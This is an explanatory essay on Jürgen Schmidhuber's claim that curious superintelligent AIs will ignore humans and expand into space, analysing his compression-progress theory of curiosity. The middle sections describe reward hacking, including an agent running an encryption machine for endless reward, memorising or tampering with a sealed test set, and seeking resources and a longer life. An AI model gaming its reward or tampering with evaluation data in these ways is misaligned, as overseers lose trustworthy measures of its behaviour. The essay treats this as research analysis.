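# Schmidhuber's claim that curious superintelligences will ignore humans and expand into space

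## What Schmidhuber claims and how the argument runs

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a Munich-born computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. With his student Sepp Hochreiter, he developed long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that companies later used for speech recognition and translation on billions of devices. He has been a director at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA) in Lugano since 1995, according to The Nomad Magazine's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. He later also took charge of the AI Initiative at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia.

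For about ten years he has also told audiences that people have little to fear from AIs much smarter than themselves. He expects such AIs to be curious, to study life and human civilization, to lose interest once they understand both, and to move out into space, where almost all energy and matter lie. He is also trying to build such AIs. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he writes that his 1987 diploma thesis already aimed at superintelligence through programs that improve their own learning algorithms, and that he is still working on it.

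### Superintelligence, reward, final goals and indifference

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), is any intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in almost all fields, including scientific creativity and social skills. The computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess.

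A reward is a number that a learning program receives and tries to make as large as possible over time. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, explained the idea with a robot. The robot receives negative numbers when its battery is low or it hits an obstacle, and positive numbers at the charging station. Its programmers don't tell it how to reach the station. They specify only that it should collect as much "pleasure" and as little "pain" as it can until the end of its life, and it works out the route by trial and error.

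The AIs in his prediction also reward themselves for learning, which is called intrinsic reward. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described artificial scientists that earn this reward whenever they find a pattern in their data that is new to them. The size of the reward is roughly the amount of storage the pattern saves. A curious AI, in this sense, gets at least part of its reward from improving its own model of the world.

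A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. The robot drives to the charging station to get the reward there, so reaching the station is a means, and a high total reward is the final goal. This distinction matters when Schmidhuber says that AIs will "set themselves their own goals", because a curious AI may pose itself a new problem every day while its final goal, the intrinsic reward, stays the same. In Bostrom's paper, the designers of a superintelligence choose its original motivations, whereas Schmidhuber emphasizes what the AIs go on to choose for themselves.

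An AI is indifferent to humans if it gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to them. This is different from losing interest in humans, which means no longer learning anything from watching them.

### The claim from 2016 to 2026

Schmidhuber made the claim at the WIRED2016 conference and repeated it often in the following year. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (June 2017), he said that AI comparable to human intelligence would arrive within the next few decades, that superhuman AI would follow very soon after, and that an AI civilization would expand into space. He told the consulting firm BCG, in its *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in other superintelligent AIs, much as politicians pay attention to other politicians and reporters to other reporters.

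In December 2017, The Hindu asked Schmidhuber whether machines would one day rule over people. The headline came from his answer: *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He said AIs will be "super interested" in humans only as long as they do not understand life and civilization. In the long run, they will prefer others of their kind, emigrate to where the resources are, and have very little to do with people.

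Schmidhuber gave the fullest version in the 2018 conversation with Fridman, an AI researcher then teaching a course at MIT. When Fridman asked about the long-term threat to civilization, Schmidhuber laid out almost the whole argument: the resources in space, AIs' early fascination with life, their loss of interest, their turn towards other AIs, and the protection he thinks this gives humans. In May 2023 he told the Guardian that AI would surpass human intelligence and pay no attention to people.

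In his opening remarks at an event of the Spanish bank BBVA in November 2024, Schmidhuber said that AIs that set their own goals would first solve many problems of interest to humankind. They would then go where most of the physical resources are, spreading through the solar system, the galaxy and eventually the visible universe. He compared this change with the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago.

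Schmidhuber was still giving this kind of talk on 9 May 2026, when he lectured on "Modern AI and the Future of the Universe" at the Dani komunikacija conference in Rovinj, Croatia. Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking about colonizing the galaxy* (2026) is a reporter's summary with a few quotations, so it is weaker evidence of his exact position than the transcripts are. According to the article, he described machines that build and correct new versions of themselves, and suggested that humanity may be the beginning of the evolution of intelligence rather than its final stage. The article does not mention curiosity about humans or the fading of that curiosity.

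### The argument in seven steps

Schmidhuber tells this as a story and not as a proof. In the podcast he starts from the resources and comes to the loss of interest afterwards. With the motives first, the steps are these:

1. Advanced AIs will set their own goals, out of curiosity.
2. They will at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilization.
3. They will lose interest in these things once they understand them.
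4. They will then care mostly about other AIs.
5. Most of the energy and matter that AIs can use is in space.
6. So they will go there.
7. So humans are mostly safe from them.

Schmidhuber supports the first step by comparing AIs with infants. He told the BBVA audience that babies learn how the world works by inventing small experiments and seeing what happens, not by downloading data. He says that AIs that learn this way have existed in his laboratory for decades, and he distinguishes them from AI tools that imitate what people have taught them. He argues that an AI without the freedom to choose its own goals will not become as smart as one that has it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he similarly says that anyone who wants to build an artificial scientist must let it pose its own questions as well as answer other people's.

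The second step extends human science to AIs. People want to know how life works, how their civilization came about, and which physical laws produced it all. AIs that came out of that civilization will want to know the same, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast Schmidhuber says they will want to understand it "completely". The third step is that they will lose interest, but only once they have that understanding. Schmidhuber supports this by saying that anybody loses interest in things he understands. His reasoning is based on the idea of intrinsic reward. If an AI is rewarded for finding new patterns, it gets no more reward from a subject once it has found them all.

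He gives two grounds for the fourth step. The first is that once AIs have understood life, their most interesting sources of information will be other AIs. The second is about shared goals. He told The Hindu that you should fear someone when you share goals and have to fight over them, which is why a man's worst enemy is another man. Shared goals are also the basis of collaboration and, in the extreme case, love. On this view, AIs will find both their rivals and their partners among other AIs, because they want the same things.

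The fifth step of the argument is about physical resources. Schmidhuber usually says that the rest of the solar system gets two billion times more solar energy than the Earth does, though he told The Hindu one billion. He also says there is plenty of material out there for robots and for factories that build copies of themselves.

In his account, the sixth step follows from AIs' need for energy and matter to compute, and for more of both to build further robots and infrastructure. He told Fridman that it seemed "inconceivable" to him that such a civilization would not expand. In a related technical note from September, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) holds that full self-improvement will take self-improving hardware in the physical world as well as better software. If so, even an AI that cared only about becoming smarter would at some point need mines and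 factories.

In the podcast, Schmidhuber describes trillions of different types of AIs, rather than one superintelligence in charge, competing in niches that open and disappear quickly. Once senders and receivers are in place, AIs will travel between them by radio, so the speed of light limits how fast they can expand. Filling the visible universe would take a few "eons", each equal to the universe's present age of 13.8 billion years.

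The seventh step is the reassuring one. Schmidhuber told Fridman that, at least in the long run, there seems to be some sort of "protection through lack of interest".

### Two motives

Schmidhuber gives the AIs one motive in steps 1 to 4 and another in steps 5 and 6. The first four steps come from a theory of curiosity. The AIs want to learn, and the theory is supposed to predict that they will look first at life and then at other AIs. In steps 5 and 6, they want energy and material to build more and bigger AIs, so where they go doesn't depend on whether they find humans interesting.

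Schmidhuber moves quickly from curiosity to wanting resources. In the BBVA talk, he goes in a single sentence from "artificial scientists" setting their own goals to their seeking out the place with the most physical resources. The obvious link is that more energy and matter allow more computation, which allows more learning, so a curious AI would want resources as a means. But either motive could exist without the other. An AI with no curiosity might want a great deal of computing power for some other purpose, and steps 5 and 6 would still apply to it. Steps 1 to 4 give a curious AI no reason to leave if it could learn all it wanted with the hardware it had.

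Schmidhuber's conclusion relies on both claims together. He argues that AIs that lose interest in people will have no reason to bother with them, and that the resources in space will draw most or all of the AIs away from Earth.

### How the versions differ

In longer interviews, Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will be interested in people at first and pay them no attention later. He describes only the later stage as protection. Headlines can give opposite impressions of his view because each covers one stage. According to The Hindu's, people are safe because AIs will be very interested in them, while in the Guardian's version AIs pay people no attention.

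The BBVA talk does not quite fit that sequence. Asked how he would like to be remembered, Schmidhuber said that AI scientists of the future will be "super interested" in how they emerged from civilization, but that only specialists, the "AI historians", will care about details such as who published what and when. He was picturing a time when AIs had already expanded into space and almost all intelligence was AI. So in his 2024 account, interest in AI's human origins narrows to specialists but does not end. These historians would study the past, though, and his answer leaves open how much they would care about any people still alive.

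Schmidhuber's accounts also differ in how they describe the AIs' move into space. In The Hindu, the AIs "emigrate" and end up far away from humans, which suggests that they leave the Earth behind. In the podcast and the BBVA talk, they expand, or spread outwards from the biosphere, so some may remain on Earth. Schmidhuber uses the two descriptions as if they were interchangeable, but only emigration puts distance between people and all of the AIs.

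His confidence varies too. When The Hindu asked whether humans could go extinct or be exterminated like the Neanderthals, he began with "No" and pointed out that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are still lots of frogs. A year later, he spoke to Fridman of "some sort of" protection in the long run. In 2024, a member of the BBVA audience asked him for reassurance about AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. He replied that he did not exactly have a reassuring message but saw little reason to worry. He used the rest of his answer to explain how to build a self-aware machine.

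### What he does not promise

Schmidhuber told The Hindu that nobody can prove or predict that AIs will always do the right thing, especially if they are smarter than their "parents", just as Einstein's parents could not have predicted what he would do. In the same answer he called artificial systems "under control", but only in the sense that engineers can trace which artificial neuron influenced which after a car crash, whereas a human driver may lie. He does not say that humans will stay in control, and in a 2011 exchange, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expected AIs to have many different goals, often at least partly in conflict with human ones.

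Schmidhuber does not promise people an important place in the future either. In his BBVA talk, he says that the near term will centre on humans, but that later developments will go where humans "won't be able to follow" and almost all intelligence will be outside human brains. He expects people to take this calmly and keep inventing what he calls luxury jobs, which nobody needs for survival and which mostly involve dealing with other people in new ways, while smarter beings elsewhere pursue their own interests.

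Schmidhuber's promise of safety also covers only deliberate harm, and in the same interview in which he ruled out extermination, he conceded that humans have wiped out many species by accident. The promise is also limited to what AIs do on their own account. When a woman in the BBVA audience asked how to prevent people from using AI for malicious purposes, he answered that "we cannot prevent that", because there is no single "us", only eight billion people with different opinions, some of whom are at war. He worries less about AI weapons than about hydrogen bombs, but he sees no way to stop the arms race. He is optimistic about the near term because he estimates that about 95 per cent of AI research aims at making human lives easier. The companies behind it want to sell people things, and people buy what they think is good for them.

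## How compression progress turns curiosity into a reward, and what would maximise it

The first step of Schmidhuber's argument is that advanced AIs will set their own goals out of curiosity. He expects this curiosity to interest them in life and human civilization. He has also given a formula for curiosity, so we can ask what an agent following it would do. Living things would compete for its attention with every other source of reward, including those it could build for that purpose.

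### The compressor and the controller

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent with two parts. The compressor finds regularities in the record of everything the agent has sensed and done, and uses them to store that record in as few bits as it can. For example, a short piece of code for Newton's law of gravity removes most of the need to store the path of every falling apple separately. The controller decides what the agent does next, such as where to point its camera or which experiment to run. It learns by trial and error, and its reward comes from improvements in the compressor.

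The better an agent can predict what it sees, the more it can compress its record of those observations. If a program correctly predicts most of them, the agent needs to store only the program, the observations the program got wrong and when they occurred.

To work out the reward, the agent counts the bits that its current compressor needs for the history so far. It then lets a learning algorithm improve the compressor, counts again on the same history, and gives the controller the difference:

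r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here r_int is the intrinsic reward, and p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after learning. The history h contains all the agent's observations, actions and rewards, in order, up to when the comparison began. C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to reproduce h exactly with p, including the length of p itself. If that length weren't counted, a compressor could copy the whole history into its own code and bring the count down to zero. Both compressors have to work on the same history because otherwise new data alone would look like a failure to learn.

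Learning and recounting can take a long time, and Schmidhuber suggests that some of it could happen while the agent "sleeps". The reward may therefore reach the controller long after the actions that earned it, and the controller has to identify those actions.

### Three streams of a million bits

Suppose the agent watches three screens that each show a million bits. So far, its compressor can shorten only long runs of the same digit.

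The screen with constant data shows only zeros. The compressor stores this as "zero, a million times". The number takes 20 bits, and the whole description takes perhaps 100. Learning can't make it much shorter, so the agent earns nothing. (A compressor that didn't yet know about runs would earn a large reward from the zeros, but only once.)

The screen with noise shows a million coin flips, and the compressor has to store every one. Learning doesn't help either, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long sequences. A compressor can shorten at most about one in 500,000 such sequences by 20 bits or more.

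The screen with the hidden rule begins with 1,000 bits chosen by coin flips. Each later block of 1,000 bits swaps the zeros and ones of the block before it. At first the compressor finds no long runs and stores all one million bits. Then the learning algorithm discovers the rule. The new compressor needs 1,000 bits for the first block and perhaps 200 for the rule, so the agent earns a reward of 998,800.

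| Screen | Bits with old compressor | Bits with new compressor | Reward for compression progress | Wrong guesses in the next million bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | about 500,000 |
| Hidden rule | 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 998,800 | 0 |

The reward depends on the observer as well as the data. The third screen would be as dull as the zeros to an agent that already knew the rule, and as dull as the coin flips to an agent whose learning algorithm could never find it.

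The controller can also learn where such rewards are likely to come from. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) imagines a world where every red box contains a new, easily learned geometric pattern and every blue box contains a white noise generator. The controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box, which it can do even in places it has never visited.

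### The noisy-TV problem

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, instead received reward in proportion to their prediction errors, on the assumption that a predictor with large errors would go on to improve. But no predictor can get better at predicting coin flips. An agent that gets a point for each wrong guess would get about 500,000 points from every million flips, however long it watched. It would soon learn the zeros and the hidden rule, which would then give it no more reward, and it would watch the coin flips forever.

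An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck watching a television that shows random static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes this as a confusion between uncertainty that more data would reduce and uncertainty from randomness in the world, which never goes away. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward from the size of the errors to the improvement in the predictor. Static produces large errors but no lasting improvement, so an ideal agent gets bored with it.

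A real agent can only estimate its improvement, and Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem. In their method, a second network learns how large the main model's errors were before its latest update, and the agent is rewarded with the difference between that expected error and its current error. They tested this in a simulation in which a small car explores a hilly track, with and without an action that replaces the agent's observations with random numbers. Adding that action reduced their agent's coverage from about 77 to 67 per cent of the possible states, while the coverage of an older method that rewards prediction errors fell from 91 to 13 per cent. Without the noise, however, four of the six rival methods explored more than theirs.

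Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, found a similar pattern with grid puzzles. Their learner could draw training examples from 24 sources that followed learnable rules and 8 that produced only noise. When rewarded for prediction error, it took 50.4 per cent of its examples from the noise. When rewarded for compression progress on a fixed set of test data, it took 21.9 per cent, only slightly less than the 25 per cent that random choice gives. Its final accuracy was also only slightly higher than with random choice. The theory is right about noise, but its practical advantage over simpler methods can be small.

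### What would earn the most

A sensible compressor never needs many more bits than the raw data contain, since it can always store them as they are. So the agent can't save many more bits over its lifetime than it takes in. The best source would look like pure noise when it arrived and shrink to almost nothing once the agent had learned something. Natural data are rarely like this. Most of a video can be predicted from the previous frame, so the compressor saves those bits at once and has little left to gain. Much of the rest is sensor noise, which the agent can never compress.

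An artificial source can come very close to the ideal. Schmidhuber presented his theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In the question session, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a machine that would give an agent more compression progress than science or art. The machine encrypts simple streams of ones and zeros with a secret key, shows the agent the result, and then reveals the key. Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published as *AI Alignment*.

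Suppose the machine picks a random 256-bit key and encrypts a billion ones with it. The output looks like a billion coin flips, so the agent has to store all of it. When the machine reveals the key, the agent can replace the record with "a billion ones, encrypted with this key". The key takes 256 bits and the number takes 30, so the new description needs about 300 bits. The agent earns about 999,999,700 bits of reward, 99.99997 per cent of the most it could get from a billion bits. The machine then picks another key and starts again. The agent has to learn the encryption method only once.

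For comparison, Schmidhuber estimates that half of the human brain's storage capacity would be enough to record a person's sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second for three billion seconds, which is longer than most lives. The full record would be 300 trillion bits, so even a perfect explanation of it couldn't save more than that. An agent that could take in a trillion bits per second would earn the same amount from the encryption machine in five minutes. It would need about 37 terabytes of storage to hold the data until the key arrived, which fits on a few hard disks.

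The agent must not know the key beforehand. If the controller chose the key itself, the key would already be part of the history and the compressor could use it from the start, so the machine needs its own source of random numbers. In terms of Schmidhuber's boxes, the agent builds an endless supply of red boxes and makes sure it doesn't know what is in them.

The trick works because the history keeps growing. The formula adds to the reward when the number of bits the agent needs falls, but doesn't subtract anything when new data push that number up. After two rounds with the machine, the agent has earned nearly two billion bits of reward, but has learned only one encryption method and two random numbers. Its history, which was empty at the start, now takes about 600 bits to describe. The agent can keep earning rewards this way for as long as the machine runs.

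The formula doesn't separate this from the activities Schmidhuber wants to explain. He says artists earn intrinsic reward by creating data with regularities that were previously unknown to them, and he counts this as creativity. The encryption machine also creates such data. People would find it pointless, but a saved bit earns the same reward whether it comes from a symphony, a law of physics or a stream of encrypted 1s.

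Yudkowsky's account makes Schmidhuber's proposal sound bolder than it is in the 2008 paper. Yudkowsky says Schmidhuber offered compression as the one goal that all advanced AIs need. The paper presents curiosity as a useful addition for agents that also have outside tasks, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm. But for compression progress, Yudkowsky's example does show the more general problem he was describing, which is that people who propose a goal for an AI tend to think of attractive ways to achieve it and may not notice that the best way is something else entirely.

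### Random seeds and computing time

Steve Rayhawk raised a closely related objection in 2009, and Looks (2010) worked it out in more detail in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. Rayhawk's version uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short random number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. The agent first sees the sequence and then looks up the seed. With a seed of n bits and a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, the agent can make the reward as large as it likes by choosing a larger n.

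Looks noticed that the size of this reward depends on how the agent accounts for computing time. If only the length of a program matters, the objection fails. The compressor doesn't need the seed, because it can describe the sequence with a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the opening bits. This description is about as short as one that contains the seed. The program might take longer than the age of the universe to finish, but this measure ignores running time. Likewise, once the agent knows how the encryption machine works, learning the latest key would barely improve its compression.

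Schmidhuber also offers a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so saving one bit counts as much as halving the running time. Looks found that under this measure the reward from the seed is at most about log n bits. The reward from the encryption machine is larger, because trying 2²⁵⁶ keys takes much longer than encrypting a billion 1s. A program that searches for the key scores roughly 520 bits, with 256 for the opening of the sequence and 264 for the running time. A program that contains the key scores 286 bits, of which 30 are for the running time. The reward is therefore about 230 bits instead of a billion. The agent could still collect it repeatedly, but the machine would lose most of its advantage over nature.

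However, both of these measures count a program that no computer could ever run as valid compression. Schmidhuber (2010) says that in practical applications the compressor will have only a constant number of computing steps per second. Such a compressor can't use the search program to predict or check anything, so it has to store the billion bits, and it again earns the full reward when it gets the key. Looks points out that the theory is meant for agents with these limits. A superintelligence would have them too. It might find weaknesses in today's encryption methods, but it could then give its machine a better method or a longer key.

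A limit on computing time helps only if the agent scores itself with an idealized measure that it can work out on paper. The encryption machine is rewarding because the agent's actual computing power is limited.

Looks suggested a different fix: giving each kind of data a weight before the agent starts learning. Progress on books or images of faces would count towards the reward, but progress on pseudorandom sequences would not. He admitted this was less elegant than the original principle. Weighting would also change the basis of Schmidhuber's prediction. If an AI studied human civilization because its designers had given that subject a high weight, its interest would come from their decision and not from curiosity as such. They could have chosen a different weight or made a mistake in setting it.

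He also made a point about impatience. Economists often assume that people value a future reward at rγᵗ, where r is its size, t is the delay and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Experiments on people and animals fit r/(1 + t) better. People who value rewards this way, which is called hyperbolic discounting, can change their minds as the rewards get closer. Suppose you can have 60 points in ten days or 100 points in eleven. The 60 points are worth 60/11, or about 5.5, to you now, and the 100 points are worth 100/12, or about 8.3, so you plan to wait for the 100. Ten days later, the 60 points are worth 60 and the 100 points, still a day away, are worth 50, so you take the 60.

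Looks thinks people like works of art that reveal themselves slowly because, left to themselves, they would grab the quick insights and spoil the rest. An AI built to Schmidhuber's design would not have this weakness, because Schmidhuber (2010) advises against discounting future rewards at all. It could spend years building a better encryption machine before getting any reward from it. Both of Looks's points are about ways human curiosity differs from pure compression progress. These differences make it harder to predict from human behaviour what an AI driven only by compression progress would do, though Schmidhuber often supports his prediction by comparing AIs with curious babies and scientists.

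### Outside rewards and realistic learners

Most agents would also have tasks to do. Schmidhuber (2008) divides the total reward into an external part, for things like reaching a goal or avoiding a wall, and the intrinsic part. An agent that spent all its time with the encryption machine would lose its external reward, which could be enough to make it stop.

The outcome depends on how the designers weigh the intrinsic and external rewards. Hou and colleagues multiply the intrinsic reward by a constant, β, before adding it to the external one. Suppose an agent can earn at most one point per second from its task and can take in 100,000 bits per second. With β set to 1, the encryption machine is worth almost 100,000 times as much as the task. With β below 1/100,000, the task is worth more. But if the agent then installs sensors that can take in a trillion bits per second, the machine is worth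 up to ten million points per second at the same β. If the designers put a fixed daily cap on the intrinsic reward, the agent might run the machine just long enough each day to reach the cap and spend the rest of its time on the task.

Outside rewards can therefore keep an agent from devoting itself to the machine, but they do so by making curiosity less important. The agent's tasks then mostly determine what it studies, so it will study people for as long as those tasks involve them. This differs from Schmidhuber's picture of AIs that follow their own interests.

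Another reply is that Yudkowsky's objection applies to a literal maximizer, and no real learning program is one. A program that learns by trial and error repeats what has worked before. If it has earned its rewards from physics and biology, it may come to value them for themselves and may not want to replace them with a source of higher reward. People may be an example, since anyone with a computer can encrypt a file, forget the key and look it up again, but nobody does this for fun.

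This is a good reply for the learning programs that exist now. It is harder to use in defence of Schmidhuber's prediction, because his own theory describes the controller as a maximizer. He defines ideal curious behaviour as choosing the actions with the highest expected total of future intrinsic reward. To approach this ideal, he suggests the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will increase its reward. He is also talking about AIs much smarter than people, and if someone in the audience could think of the encryption machine, a superintelligence could too. It might still prefer biology because of how it was trained, but the formula alone gives no reason to expect that.

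The difficulty remains in Schmidhuber's most recent theoretical work on curiosity, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026). The paper points out that an agent needs to know what will be interesting before it spends effort on it, whereas the original formula gives the answer only afterwards. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two standard assumptions about what kinds of data the world contains, recent progress is the best sign of future progress. The chance of another breakthrough falls by about half with every extra bit of model complexity that the agent explores without finding anything new. By that rule, the encryption machine looks like an excellent source of future progress, because its last breakthrough is always recent. They add that an experienced agent would also learn which kinds of data tend to yield progress.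 This would favour the machine too, because an agent that had used it before would know that its data does.

### Rewards for progress on a sealed test set

Schmidhuber's formula lets the agent choose the data that determine its score. Mittal and Gupta see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once someone tries hard to increase it. In their scheme, the designers set aside test data, called the sealed audit, that the agent can't choose, change or train on. After each round of learning, the designers measure the model's prediction error on these data. The agent gains reward equal to any fall in the error and loses reward if the error rises.

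Suppose the error starts at 5.0 and then moves to 4.2, 4.6 and 3.9. The agent earns 0.8, loses 0.4 and earns 0.7, for a total of 1.1. This total is the first error minus the last, whatever path the error takes between them, so the agent can increase it only by getting better at predicting the test data. The encryption machine would be useless to the agent, because knowing the keys to some encrypted data doesn't help it predict anything in the test set.

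Both the fixed data and the negative rewards are necessary. When Mittal and Gupta scored their agent on data from its own stream, as Schmidhuber's formula does, the reward was about 40 times the real progress. When they left out the negative rewards, the agent could earn reward by forgetting something and learning it again. It collected 1.4 points this way while its model got slightly worse.

In practice, the designers can only use a finite sample of test data, which may be unrepresentative. Mittal and Gupta prove that the total reward can then exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between a model's error on the sample and its error on the full range of data, for any model the agent could end up with. In their experiments, quadrupling the sample size roughly halved Δ. They also had a computer check the core of the proof.

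The proof gives no useful protection if the agent can memorize the sample. In one experiment, an agent that trained directly on 24 test examples seemed to improve by 2.4 points, while its error on new data rose by 1.5. In another, an attacking program saw only its score after each attempt, never the examples themselves. With 200 examples and 8,000 attempts, it still pushed its score beyond the proven limit in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or using a fresh part of the sample each time stopped it. These were small experiments with simple models, but they suggest that a program doesn't need to be very intelligent to find flaws in a reward for learning.

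If Schmidhuber's AIs had a reward like this, it would answer Yudkowsky's objection. But someone would have to decide in advance what the AI should understand, and put that into the test set. A test set about living things, for example, would produce an AI with a strong interest in biology. This doesn't fit well with AIs that set their own goals. The designers would also have to keep the test data out of reach of an AI much smarter than they are. The AI would have a strong reason to tamper with the data, because replacing it with a million zeros would immediately earn a nearly perfect score. Mittal and Gupta assume in their proof that the AI can't do this, and they say that their result is not a safety guarantee.

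### Consequences for the first step

An AI can be curious in Schmidhuber's sense and have little interest in nature. It could set its own goals every day and still devote nearly all of them to encrypted data. So his prediction that AIs will be fascinated by life holds only if designers choose the right weights, tasks or test data, or if training leaves the AI with an interest in real things. Any of these is possible, and an AI trained on human books and biological data might well have such an interest. But the prediction then depends on how people build and train the AI, whereas Schmidhuber presents it as following from curiosity in general.

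An AI with an encryption machine would still want energy and hardware, because its reward depends on how many bits it can produce, take in and store every second. Doubling its machines, sensors, memory and power would about double its reward, with no obvious limit. It would also want to keep going for as long as possible, since Schmidhuber's definition of total reward covers the agent's whole remaining life and includes the possibility of extending it. MIRI expects agents with many other goals to seek resources and computing power too.

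The objection therefore weakens Schmidhuber's account of what AIs will find interesting, but it also implies that a curious AI would have a clear reason to want more energy and matter than the Earth can supply. Such an AI might never go through the early period of fascination with people. It could see them from the beginning mainly as competitors for electricity and computers.

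## Whether a curious AI would lose interest in humans

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber supported the third step of his argument by comparing AIs with people, who lose interest in things they understand. According to Teslarati, he also spent hours trying to allay Elon Musk's fears about AI with the same argument. His formula for curiosity supports a more exact version of the comparison, because it implies that an agent can earn only a limited reward from a limited amount of data.

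### The most a fixed record can pay

Imagine an AI that has the complete archive of a village that no longer exists. With its first compressor, p₀, it needs 1,000 million bits to store the archive, h. It then makes a series of discoveries, and each one gives it a better compressor and a reward equal to the bits saved. When we add up the rewards, every code length except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

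[C(p₀, h) − C(p₁, h)] + [C(p₁, h) − C(p₂, h)] + … + [C(pₙ₋₁, h) − C(pₙ, h)] = C(p₀, h) − C(pₙ, h)

So the total is the first code length minus the last. Here is how it might go, in millions of bits:

| Discovery | Before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villagers' language | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Customs of marriage and inheritance | 600 | 450 | 150 |
| The cycle of planting and harvest | 450 | 390 | 60 |
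| A feud between two families | 390 | 370 | 20 |
| One clerk's spelling habits | 370 | 365 | 5 |
| Total | | | 635 |

The AI could never earn more than 1,000 million bits of reward from the archive, because no description can be shorter than zero bits. If it studied the archive forever, its average reward per day would fall towards zero.

The rewards don't have to shrink at every step, as they do in the table. Newton's law explained most of the observed motions of apples and planets, and Einstein explained the remaining deviations more than two centuries later. But a late discovery like Einstein's still uses up part of the same fixed total.

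Schmidhuber's third step is strongest when applied to the AIs' own origins, because these are in the past. In a talk transcribed by organism.earth, he dates the start of civilization to about 13,000 years ago. Unless archaeologists find more, the record of those years is fixed, like the village archive.

### New data from a living civilization

People who are still alive keep adding to the record. The sum then has an extra term for every new batch of data:

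total reward = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ − C(pₙ, hₙ)

Here a₁ is the length of the first record, and each later a is the number of bits needed to store a new batch before the agent has learned from it. The last term is the length of the whole record at the end. New data therefore raise the limit on the total reward, and the limit grows without bound if the data keep coming. If the village still existed and sent the AI 100 million bits a year, and the AI later learned to compress each year's record to 90 million, it would earn a reward of 10 million bits every year.

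Schmidhuber explains that a listener won't choose a song he has just heard ten times in a row, because it has become too predictable. The listener may well choose another song, though, so Schmidhuber's comparison with people who lose interest in what they understand fits a single song better than it fits music as a whole.

If each person's senses take in 100,000 bits per second, as Schmidhuber estimates, eight billion people together take in 800 trillion bits per second. Most of this repeats what an AI would already know. A compressor that has seen many faces stores a typical face and records only how each new one differs. A new face brings no curiosity reward unless those differences contain a pattern the compressor has missed. The same may be true of lives, since people go to school, fall in love and quarrel over money in much the same ways.

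In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit, and call the length of this program the data's "epiplexity", or learnable structure. The bits that the program can't predict count as random for that observer. A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to take the number of bits needed to encode each piece of data when it arrived, subtract the number the final model would need, and add up the differences. For a compressor of fixed size, this sum equals the total reward in the formula above.

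For data that follow the usual learning curves of neural networks, and with ample computing power, they find that

S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

where S is the epiplexity, D is the amount of data, and β and D₀ are constants for that kind of data. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data contains five times as much learnable structure, and a thousand times as much contains about 126 times. The reward per page falls by half in the first case and to about an eighth in the second, but it never reaches zero. This favours continued interest, though weakly. The curve assumes more data of the same kind, and nobody has measured it at anything like the scale of a civilization studied for centuries. On the other hand, people also invent new kinds of things to learn about.

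Finzi and colleagues compared types of data and found that text from the web had the most learnable structure, followed by records of chess games, then small images. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random to the models, mostly the exact values of pixels. Estimates for a trillion units of data also put language ahead of images and video. An AI choosing among these sources would have good reason to read what people write. The comparison did not include genomes, telescope data or anything written by a superintelligence.

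### Knowing the laws without predicting the people

Schmidhuber told Fridman that the universe may run on very simple code. If so, a short program could generate all of history, including everyone who has ever lived, and an AI that found it would have an extremely short description of humankind.

However, the AI would have to run this program to learn anything about a particular person. Finzi and colleagues think that simulating natural data from the basic laws of physics would probably take more computation than any physically possible observer could do. Observers have to use higher-level patterns instead, such as cells, habits and markets, and describing all of these takes far more bits than describing the laws.

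One experiment used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A neural network had to predict the row many steps ahead. With little computing power, the best networks appeared to learn the shapes that move along the row and what happens when they collide. As computing power increased, they learned more of these patterns. Above a certain threshold, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably because it had found the simple rule and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly. The amount of learned structure then dropped abruptly. An AI could run out of things to learn about a toy world like this after one discovery, but it could do the same with people only if it had enough computing power.

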